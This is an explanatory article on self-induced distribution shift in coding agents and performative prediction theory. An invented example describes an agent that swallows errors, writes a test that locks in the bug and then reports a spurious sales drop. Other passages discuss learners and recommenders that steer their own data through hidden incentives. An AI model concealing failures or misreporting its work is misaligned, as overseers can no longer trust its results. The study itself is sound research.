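# Self-induced distribution shift in AI agents that edit their own working environment

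## How an agent's edits change its later working conditions

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and change a software project with little supervision. Its changes remain after a task ends, so the next task starts from them. Self-induced distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own earlier actions. The idea comes from research on systems such as news recommenders, which can alter the tastes of the readers whose clicks they predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave it the name "auto-induced". For coding agents, the practical worry is that mistakes or poor design in early work make later work harder, and that errors then compound.

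### An invented example

In this invented example, a company owns several shops, and a program imports their sales into a database every night. Over several weeks, an agent receives four tasks, each in a fresh session. The agent can read the project's files but has no memory of earlier sessions.

The agent's first task is to stop the import from crashing. It crashes because the Lyon shop writes prices with a decimal comma ("12,50") where the program expects a point. The agent stops the crashes by adding an error handler that skips any row the program cannot read and reports success, which programmers call swallowing an error.

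Next, someone asks the agent to write tests for the import. The agent reads the code to learn what the import should do, finds that it skips unreadable rows, and writes a test that passes only if those rows are skipped. The third task is a monthly sales report. Lyon made 200 sales that month, but the import skipped the 150 that had a comma in the price, so the database and the report both show 50. A manager complains that the Lyon figure looks wrong and asks the agent to fix it. The agent finds that the report matches the database and that the import's tests pass. It concludes that sales in Lyon really fell and adds a caption to the report saying so.

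In the first task, a crash showed which row was causing the problem. By the fourth, the agent no longer has that clue, and the test it wrote counts as evidence against the true explanation. If anyone now repairs the import, that test will fail.

The process begins with code that conceals failures, which is an ordinary fault. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) scanned 955 files attributed to AI and 955 matched files written by people for concealed failures. It flagged 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. The comparison is observational, and people also write code that swallows errors. The human files did worse on a different check, for background tasks that nothing supervises.

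### Self-induced and external shift

A distribution here means the kinds of inputs a system receives and how often it receives each. Distribution shift is a change in that distribution between training or testing and deployment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night.

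Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often each input x occurs. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the right answer y to a given input x. The Lyon case has a version of each. The agent encounters code with swallowed errors more often, which is covariate shift. Concept shift arises if the agent looks only at the report and the test results, because the same report and results that would indicate a weak month in a healthy project indicate a broken import in this one.

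Neither term refers to the cause of a shift, which determines whether it is self-induced. A shift is self-induced if the inputs would not have changed had the system done nothing. Krueger and colleagues describe a crash predictor trained on summer data that then encounters snowy roads. The snow would have fallen anyway, so this shift is external. Other researchers call self-induced shifts endogenous and external shifts exogenous. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses "performative" and "intrinsic" drift for much the same distinction.

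For a coding agent, external shift is a new version of a library or a colleague's change to the same files. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests how agents cope with such changes partway through a task. The benchmark saves an agent's state mid-task, then runs the rest of the task twice, once in an unchanged workspace and once after an outside change. The 17 coding-agent systems tested often failed after the change on tasks they completed in the unchanged workspace.

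Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, observe that shift in practice is rarely purely of one kind. A small software project shows how an agent's edits and outside changes can combine. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, had agents carry out sequences of real maintenance tasks. One task was to make a scheduling library, parse_crontab, work under Python 3. The original developers had defined a replacement for an outdated function name once, for the whole module, but the agent corrected only the places that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's real history relied on the module-wide definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed during a task unrelated to the original change. The failure required both the agent's narrow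 edit and someone else's later code, so assigning it wholly to either would be arbitrary.

### A fixed model with moving inputs

None of this requires the model to learn anything. The weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds, can stay exactly as they were. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, write the process as

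yᵢ = π_θ(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the specification for step i, yᵢ₋₁ is the workspace left by the previous step, and π_θ is the agent with weights θ. θ has no step number because the agent is the same at every step. Each step begins in a fresh container (an isolated computing environment) without the earlier conversation. Only the working directory carries over, so the agent's earlier actions can affect step i only through yᵢ₋₁.

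Even a new copy of the model, started weeks later by a different employee, therefore receives the same altered inputs. Some agents also change themselves between tasks by revising their own prompts, tools or weights, so both the agent and its inputs change. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this makes results hard to reproduce. With a fixed model, changes in performance are easier to explain, since on comparable tasks they must come from the inputs or from chance.

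### The working state

The working state is everything that persists between an agent's tasks: code, tests, notes, data, configuration and running services. The agent itself can produce most of it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, none of them typed by a person. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the application, tests, documentation, monitoring dashboard definitions and the configuration for continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change.

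An agent's edits affect its later work most directly through code, because the next task has to call, change or imitate that code. Inherited code is any code already present when a task begins, whoever wrote it. Lopopolo reports that Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository, including the poor ones, and that this leads to drift. Pan and colleagues observed an instance of this under controlled conditions. In a project called python_unidiff, an agent had to add a function that reads a text string, and it wrongly dropped the line endings when it split the string into lines. In its next, closely related task, it found its own line-splitting code, reused the method and failed. The same agent solved that second task when it started from the developers' code.

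An agent usually decides whether it has finished by running tests, including ones it wrote earlier. A test with a wrong expectation, like the one in the Lyon case, makes faulty code pass and a correct fix fail. Instruction files and notes affect the agent even sooner, often before it has opened any code. Many projects keep a file called AGENTS.md that the software around the model loads into every session. In the OpenAI project, Codex wrote the first version of that file too. Lopopolo found that one large manual soon filled with stale rules, which agents could not tell from current ones.

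Stored data differs from all of these because correcting the program does not correct the records. Repairing the Lyon import would not restore the 150 missing sales. Somebody would have to import them again, which is possible only if the shop's original files still exist. The inability to undo changes to data was central to several known incidents with live databases.

Changes to configuration and infrastructure alter what the agent can observe. *Mining the Self-Rewriting System* (Darbari, Salavati and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case from telephone networks. An agent follows a runbook, a written procedure for operators, and changes a setting, which alters the network's measurements. Engineers then retrain an anomaly detector on those measurements. The detector's explanations influence what a second agent cites in its reports, and those reports are added to the library from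 which the first agent draws its runbooks. When quality later drops, alarms may go off at several points in the loop without showing where the problem began. Unlike the Lyon case, this one includes a model that is retrained, but the agent can alter the measurements just by changing a setting.

### Debt, regressions and hidden tests

A working state can get worse without containing any errors. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for design shortcuts that save work now but make later changes harder. The metaphor comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on financial software. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise, the time people spend working on code that is not quite right is the interest, and he warned that the debt could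 bring whole engineering organisations to a standstill.

Cunningham had in mind code that worked and that customers accepted. Orlanski and colleagues give a present-day example of a tool for searching source code that at first has to handle only Python. An agent that writes Python's rules into every part of the program passes the first round, but must rewrite much of it when the tool has to support JavaScript and C++, and again when Go, Rust and Java are added. The swallowed error in the Lyon case is different because the program was wrong from the first night. Better design would reduce the rewriting in the search tool, while the Lyon error called for better checking.

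A regression occurs when an edit breaks something that used to work. Software teams guard against regressions by rerunning old tests after each change, which helps only if those tests are right. Researchers therefore score agents with hidden tests, which the agents can't see and so can't change to fit their own mistakes. Pan and colleagues took most of their hidden tests from the original developers and kept a task only if its tests failed before the developers' change and passed after it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 successive requests and ran hidden tests after each request. They define a "silent miss" as a case where an agent submits work as finished but the hidden tests for that request fail. The agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a silent miss.

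Hidden tests can depend on the developers' coding habits as well as on the required behaviour. Pan and colleagues found that 26% of the failures that later tasks inherited involved missing names, missing attributes or mismatched function signatures. In some of these cases, the agent may have made a workable choice that differed from the developers'. When the study counted only inherited failures in which the code ran and gave a wrong result, the harm to later tasks was smaller but still present.

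### Three claims

The Lyon story combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that faults accumulate, which happens whenever an agent sometimes makes mistakes and seldom goes back to fix them. Suppose each task has a 4% chance of failure, whatever came before. The chance of completing twenty tasks without a failure is then 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Cuadron and Gupta found failure rates of 3–6% per request. Compounded over twenty requests, these rates roughly match the share of chains their agents completed without a failure, which was 28% to 56%. The share of flawless projects can therefore fall steeply even if the agent works as well on its last task as on its first.

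The second claim is that inherited faults make later work worse. Comparing failure counts before and after a fault cannot establish this, because hard tasks tend to cluster. Cuadron and Gupta saw requests fail about twice as often on a broken repository as on a clean one, but part of the difference arose because requests that follow a failure are harder anyway. To control for difficulty, they ran the same requests from the developers' code at the same point in the project. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower, which supports the claim.

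The third claim is that the agent's own edits are the cause. If an agent struggles in a codebase that people left in disorder years before it arrived, the second claim holds but the third fails. Researchers can test the third claim by giving the agent the same task after two different edit histories, its own and somebody else's, as Pan and colleagues did with agents' and developers' changes. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) builds a similar comparison from pairs of dependent tasks. Even a clear difference would not show whether the agent's history is worse because it contains faults or because agent-written code is harder to extend even when it is correct.

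The definition does not require the shift to be harmful. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm, which is meant to change the data it works from by preventing crashes. An agent that adds a sound test or simplifies a tangled module also improves the conditions of its next task. In the OpenAI project, engineers once spent every Friday cleaning up after Codex. They then set up recurring background tasks in which Codex looks for departures from the project's rules and proposes small repairs. Lopopolo reports that people can review most of these repairs in under a minute.

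Pan and colleagues found some quantitative evidence for the benign kind as well. They looked at 619 later tasks for which the agent's inherited code passed every earlier test but did not already solve the new task. The agent succeeded from its own history but not from the developers' history in 53 of these tasks, and the reverse happened in 36. Success only from its own history was more likely when the agent's earlier edits had touched functions that the new task also needed to change. Pan and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the difference between 53 and 36 could be due to chance.

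## Theory of learners that change their own data

Most of the mathematics of self-induced shift comes from work on models whose predictions influence what they predict, which are simpler than coding agents. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends so many drivers there that the road fills up. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of such cases.

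The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose that publishing a forecast ŷ of a candidate's share of the vote leads to an actual share R(ŷ). The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. If R is continuous (its graph has no jumps), such a forecast must exist, because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Performative prediction applies the same idea to machine-learning models, which make a separate prediction for each person or case.

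### The distribution map

Let θ again stand for a model's weights, also called its parameters. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys the model with those parameters. In ordinary machine learning, D(θ) would be the same for every θ. A model's average loss on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

Here z is a data point, ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on that point, and E is the average. θ appears twice because the model makes the predictions and also influences the data used to score them. Under this map, deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before, so the map is a rough fit for a codebase where old faults persist.

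Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining. In the theory, each round of retraining picks the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E_{z∼D(θₜ)} [ℓ(z; θ)]

A model is performatively stable if it is the best response to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Neither property implies the other.

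Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A team can collect data from the deployed model, retrain, and see whether anything changes. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that checking optimality means comparing the model with every other model, each on the data it would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never provide evidence against the model that generated them.

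### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Before each flip the model sees a signal X, either +1 or −1, and forecasts the chance of heads as ½ + θX. The actual chance is

½ + μX + εθX

The number μ measures how informative the signal is about the coin flip regardless of any forecast, and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the flip. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

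Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and start with θ = 0, a model that always forecasts 50%. After a signal of +1, heads come up 70% of the time, so the best fit to these data is θ = 0.2, where someone who ignored the effect of the forecast would stop. Deploying 0.2 raises the chance of heads to 74%, so retraining gives 0.24, and the next round gives 0.248. Each step follows the rule θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ, which settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that point the model's forecast of 75% matches how often heads come up.

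A better model exists all the same. For this coin the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads after +1 | Actual chance of heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| Ignores its own effect | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
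| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model describes the coin less accurately than the stable one, forecasting 83.3% when the true probability is 76.7%. It still has the lower loss because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict. At the stable point, the entire loss of 0.1875 comes from the coin's randomness. At the optimum, randomness contributes 0.1789 and the exaggeration adds 0.0044, for a total of 0.1833.

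### When retraining converges

Retraining settled quickly in this example because the forecast moved the coin only a little. Perdomo and colleagues turn "a little" into an exact condition. They call a distribution map ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

The right-hand side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. A small ε therefore means that similar models lead to similar data.

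The condition also depends on the loss. Strong convexity, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, so a large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point. Smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's short proof considers two deployed models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss differs by at most βεd. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, this change in slope moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, and the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. For the coin, β and γ both equal 2, so the factor is 0.2. This matches the successive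 distances from the stable value of 0.25, which are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the factor approaches 1. With a factor of 0.2, three rounds remove 99% of the initial distance. Removing that much can take 44 rounds with a factor of 0.9 and 459 with a factor of 0.99. Each round may mean deploying a model and waiting for the world to react, which could take years for a bank's lending model.

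Above the threshold, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if any one of the three assumptions fails, retraining never converges on some problems. In their simplest example, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is ½ or more, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No stable model exists because the outcome jumps at ½, and the 1954 argument applies only to responses without jumps.

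Jumps like this occur wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. In data from Wisconsin public schools, actual graduation rates change suddenly at the cutoff.

### Results for stronger feedback

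Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by letting the learner choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They proved that any no-regret algorithm yields a stable mixture, however strongly or abruptly the data respond. In the alternating example, retraining on all the data so far, instead of the latest batch, is enough. Starting from 0, the predictions run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and gradually approach ½.

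However, Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete above the threshold. It is therefore among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class that computer scientists believe has no fast general method.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes another approach to strong feedback. He assumes that the average outcome is αf* + bf, where f is the model's prediction, b is the strength of its influence, and f* is a "stable signal", something about each case that the model cannot change, such as the quality of a video. He then adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which gives the update

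fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + bfₜ)/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0 this has the same form as the coin's rule. If α = 1, b = 2 and the stable signal for some case is 1, unpenalised retraining from 0 produces 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, growing without limit. With a penalty of δ = 4, retraining settles at ⅓. In general, it converges when b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The penalty makes the predictions the wrong size, but they remain proportional to the stable signal and so rank the cases correctly.

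Hardt also shows how to calculate the strength of the influence from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, the strength is the second change in the parameter divided by the first. The coin's parameter rose by 0.2 and then by 0.04, so the ratio is 0.2, which equals ε. This method assumes that nothing else changed between the rounds. If external shift also occurred, the ratio reflects both causes.

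Kehrenberg and colleagues describe several other extensions. Li and Wai studied losses that are not bowl-shaped, the usual case in practice, and proved convergence only to approximately stable models. Mofakhami and colleagues made the theory more usable for neural networks by measuring sensitivity by a model's outputs, since very different parameters can give the same predictions. Piliouras and Yu found that retraining can become chaotic when several organisations deploy models to one population. Others have added memory to the distribution map.

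There is little real-world data to test these theorems against. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments therefore take a fixed dataset, such as one of loan applicants, and add a made-up response to the model. They can confirm that the algorithms behave as the mathematics predicts, but they don't measure ε in a real deployment.

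### Convergence to a bad model

Even when retraining converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within a distance of 2L_zε/γ of each other, where L_z bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound can be too loose to rule out any model.

In their counterexample, the outcome is always z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. The performative risk is then −0.25θ², so the best models are θ = −1 and θ = 1, and the worst is θ = 0. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each time, so a model that starts at θ = 1 moves to 0.75, then to about 0.56, and on towards 0. The convergence condition holds because 0.75 is less than 1. Each new model fits the latest data better than the previous model did,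 but has a higher loss after deployment.

Miller and colleagues found a second threshold, γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. If ε is below it and the distribution map meets a condition they call mixture dominance, the performative risk is bowl-shaped and standard search methods can find the optimum. For the coin this threshold is ½, where the term (1 − 2ε)θ² in its performative risk changes sign.

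The counterexample shows why it is risky to judge a self-induced shift by the system's own recent data. A process can stabilize and pass every check on current conditions while those conditions get worse.

### Learning and steering

The coin and the counterexample both leave room for a better model that retraining does not find. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model deployed at present and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on data D:

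PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the new model's loss under current conditions, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracketed part is the change in loss caused by moving the data, which they call steering. Replacing the stable coin model, 0.25, with the optimal one, 0.333, would raise the loss under current conditions from 0.1875 to 0.1944. Steering would then lower it by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

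Retraining treats the current data as fixed, so its calculation includes only the rise and it stays at 0.25. Another procedure could deploy several models, each with its own coin, and keep the one with the lowest loss afterwards. It would select 0.333 over 0.25, although nobody programmed it to influence the coin.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the largest average change that a firm can cause in its users' data. Under suitable conditions, the firm's possible gain from steering that data is at most proportional to this power, so a firm with none can improve only by learning. In a simple market model, two firms offering interchangeable services are enough to leave each with no performative power, because users can switch.

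### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied when learners change their own data in practice. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. For example, every model would score higher by memorising its test data, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

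A news recommender has an incentive to drive readers away if some readers' clicks are harder to predict than others'. The incentive can remain hidden from a learner that gets feedback on one click at a time, because the benefit comes only later, after the audience has changed. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) later discusses auto-induced shift as a cause of misalignment, the failure of a system to do what people intend. It warns that the shift can worsen when developers repeatedly train on preferences that earlier versions of the system altered.

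The behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. The agent in the Lyon example gained nothing by swallowing the import error, but it still changed the conditions of its later work.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two environments, which they call unit tests, simple enough that any learner should pursue an incentive once it is revealed. In both, the learner can improve its later results by changing its own data, and it passes the test if it refrains.

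In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and so perfectly predictable. Predicting 0.5 instead of zero adds 0.25 to the expected squared error immediately, while the reduction in error comes a round later.

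The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates receives 0 per round, and one that always defects receives −½. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Defecting counts as passing the test because an agent that disregards later rewards has no reason to alter its later circumstances.

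Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. It used the same measure of performance as before, and each learner still optimised only for the present. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed the tests.

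One reason is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do. The outer loop compares scores at the end of each interval, when a learner that cooperated earlier has a higher reward and is therefore more likely to survive and be copied. To check this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

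Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with intervals of a single step. This happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so is collecting the reward for it. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and at first earns ½ because of its own earlier cooperation, so selection replaces a second learner with a copy of it. Two rounds later, both defectors earn −½ and rank below the cooperators, so selection starts to replace them with copies of the cooperators.

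The same correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Krueger and colleagues set it to consider only immediate reward, yet in 10 of 30 runs the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly experienced cooperating right after it had cooperated, which pays 0, and defecting right after it had defected, which pays −½. These failures required a particular starting point, including one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without a starting point of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a learner set to consider only immediate reward can still respond to a long-term incentive, but its failure rate can't be applied to other set-ups.

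### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It places several learners in separate copies of an environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that takes its place, not its own score, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. In the Q-learning experiment, context swapping eliminated the runs with mostly cooperative behaviour.

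The researchers next simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts what each user will click and uses these predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article always increases that user type's interest in similar ones, which is concept shift. Users also return more or less often depending on how much the top article interests them, which is covariate shift. Some self-induced shift therefore happens under any recommender, so the experiment could only test whether population-based training increases it.

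Krueger and colleagues ran 20 paired trials with 20 learners each. Accuracy improved faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, but the user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training was associated with more shift above 60% accuracy and less shift at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues took this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive to cause shift. The comparison is hard to interpret causally, though, because a uniform audience is easier to predict and so raises accuracy by itself.

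Context swapping failed in this simulation. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the shift, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies diverge. The copies start with the same users, but each soon develops its own audience, so a recommender that suits one may not suit another. Copies of a codebase would presumably diverge too once different agents edited them.

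## Theory of changes that persist and accumulate

The distribution map makes the data depend only on the current model, so it does not fit a codebase, where earlier edits remain and also affect the data.

### Data that depend on history

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to cases like this. Their main example is lending. When a bank changes its criteria, applicants adjust from wherever the old criteria left them, and some learn of the change later than others. The distribution map therefore gives way to a transition map, Tr, which takes the previous data as well as the new model:

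dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of data in round t, and θₜ is the model used in that round. The process is stateful, meaning it depends on the whole history of models, because dₜ₋₁ already contains the effects of the earlier ones.

Brown and colleagues give a small example in which the outcome is a single number, d, and the model's prediction is also a single number, θ:

Tr(d; θ) = 1 + εd + εθ

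With ε = 0.6, an initial outcome of 1, and a prediction held at 1, the outcome moves to 2.2, then 2.92, then 3.35, and approaches 4. The prediction was exactly right at the start but ends up 3 too low, even though the model never changed. In the theory, 4 is a fixed point for this model, meaning that once the data reach it, continued use of the same model keeps them there.

The convergence condition also changes. A transition map is ε-jointly sensitive if

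W₁(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; θ′)) ≤ ε W₁(d, d′) + ε‖θ − θ′‖

The first term on the right limits how much of the difference between two histories survives a round. The second limits the effect of switching models, as in the original theory. If ε is below 1, every model has exactly one fixed point, and the data approach it from any start. Retraining in every round needs more than that. It converges if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

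where β and γ are again the smoothness and curvature of the loss. Without memory the limit was ε < γ/β. When β and γ are equal, memory lowers the limit on ε from 1 to ½.

The same example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. With squared loss, retraining sets each prediction to the last outcome, so the update is θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2εθₜ. If ε is 0.4, the predictions settle at 5. If ε is 0.6, they run 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and grow without limit, although the data would settle if the team stopped retraining the model. If the outcome were 1 + 0.6θ, with no memory, the predictions would settle at 2.5 even with retraining.

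The condition is hard to meet for anything that changes slowly. Since β can't be smaller than γ, ε must be below ½, so any difference between two histories has to shrink by more than half in each round. After five rounds, at most about 3% of it could remain, and few codebases replace their contents that fast.

A special case called geometric decay shows what slower change does:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

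In each round, a share δ of the data changes in response to the current model, and the rest stays the same. Setting δ to 1 gives the original theory. If each task rewrote a random 2% of a codebase (δ = 0.02), about half of today's code would remain after 34 tasks.

In the coin example from the basic theory, each round of retraining removed 80% of the remaining distance to the stable model. With δ = 0.1, each round removes 8%, so getting 99% of the way takes 56 rounds instead of 3. Retraining still converges to 0.25, even though this slow coin does not meet the general condition, which is sufficient but not always necessary. Early measurements are misleading because the first round moves the parameter by 0.02 instead of 0.2. A team that looked only at that round could conclude that the forecast hardly affects the coin.

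One response is to wait until the data have nearly settled before retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three groups of loan applicants, which reacted to a new model immediately, one round late and two rounds late. Waiting required fewer retrainings when the applicants' response was weak or moderate, but it always took longer overall. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), so the two can be further apart. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a real population follows a fixed transition map.

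### A guarantee for any history

Farina and Perdomo do without the transition map. In the stateful part of their 2026 paper, the data in round t may depend in any way on all the models so far. They prove that a no-regret algorithm still produces what they call a performatively stable sequence. On average over T rounds,

loss of the models actually used ≤ loss of the best single model on the same data + Regret/T

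and the last term shrinks towards zero. The proof works because regret guarantees already allow for an opponent who picks the worst possible data after seeing the model. A history of bad edits can't be worse than that.

The limitation of such a general result is that it compares agents "on the same data". Suppose a hasty agent fails 10% of tasks in tidy code and 40% in messy code, while a careful agent fails 15% and 45%. The hasty agent makes the code messy and the careful one keeps it tidy. If both are compared on the messy code that the hasty agent left, the hasty agent looks better, failing 40% of tasks against the careful agent's 45%. Yet a project run by the careful agent from the start would have had a failure rate of 15%. Comparing agents on an inherited workspace can show which one copes better with a mess, but finding out which one makes less mess requires running each in its own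 workspace from the start.

### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on imitation learning studies persistence by counting mistakes. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions, so it trains only on situations the expert encountered. After a mistake, it may face situations the expert never encountered, where its training is a poor guide.

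Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε here be the learner's average error rate in the expert's situations, and T the number of steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the expected number would be Tε. When they do, the bound is T²ε. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, the expected number without such effects is 0.5, and the bound with them is 25.

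The average number of errors reaches 25 only if the risk is concentrated at the start. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps could mean a 50% chance of a mistake at the first step and no chance of one afterwards. If a mistake at the first step makes all 50 steps wrong, half the runs contain 50 errors and the other half contain none, which averages 25. Spreading the same risk evenly across the steps halves that average, because many first mistakes then come late and affect few steps.

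*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training the program receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. The paper's formula for the expected number of errors gives 9.4 for the same 1% and 50 steps. The table compares this figure with simple calculations under other assumptions.

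| What follows a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Steps stay wrong for four steps on average | 1.8 |
| Steps stay wrong until another mistake cancels the first | 9.4 |
| Every later step is wrong | 10.9 |
| Every later step is wrong, and all the risk falls on the first step | 25 |

Recovery therefore matters more here than the error rate, which is 1% in all five rows even though the results differ by a factor of 50. Ross and colleagues measure recovery by u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the whole task is then at most uTε, provided ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into. If an expert could always repair the damage at a cost of 4, this limit would be 2. If no repair were possible, u could be as large as T, and the limit would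 again be 25.

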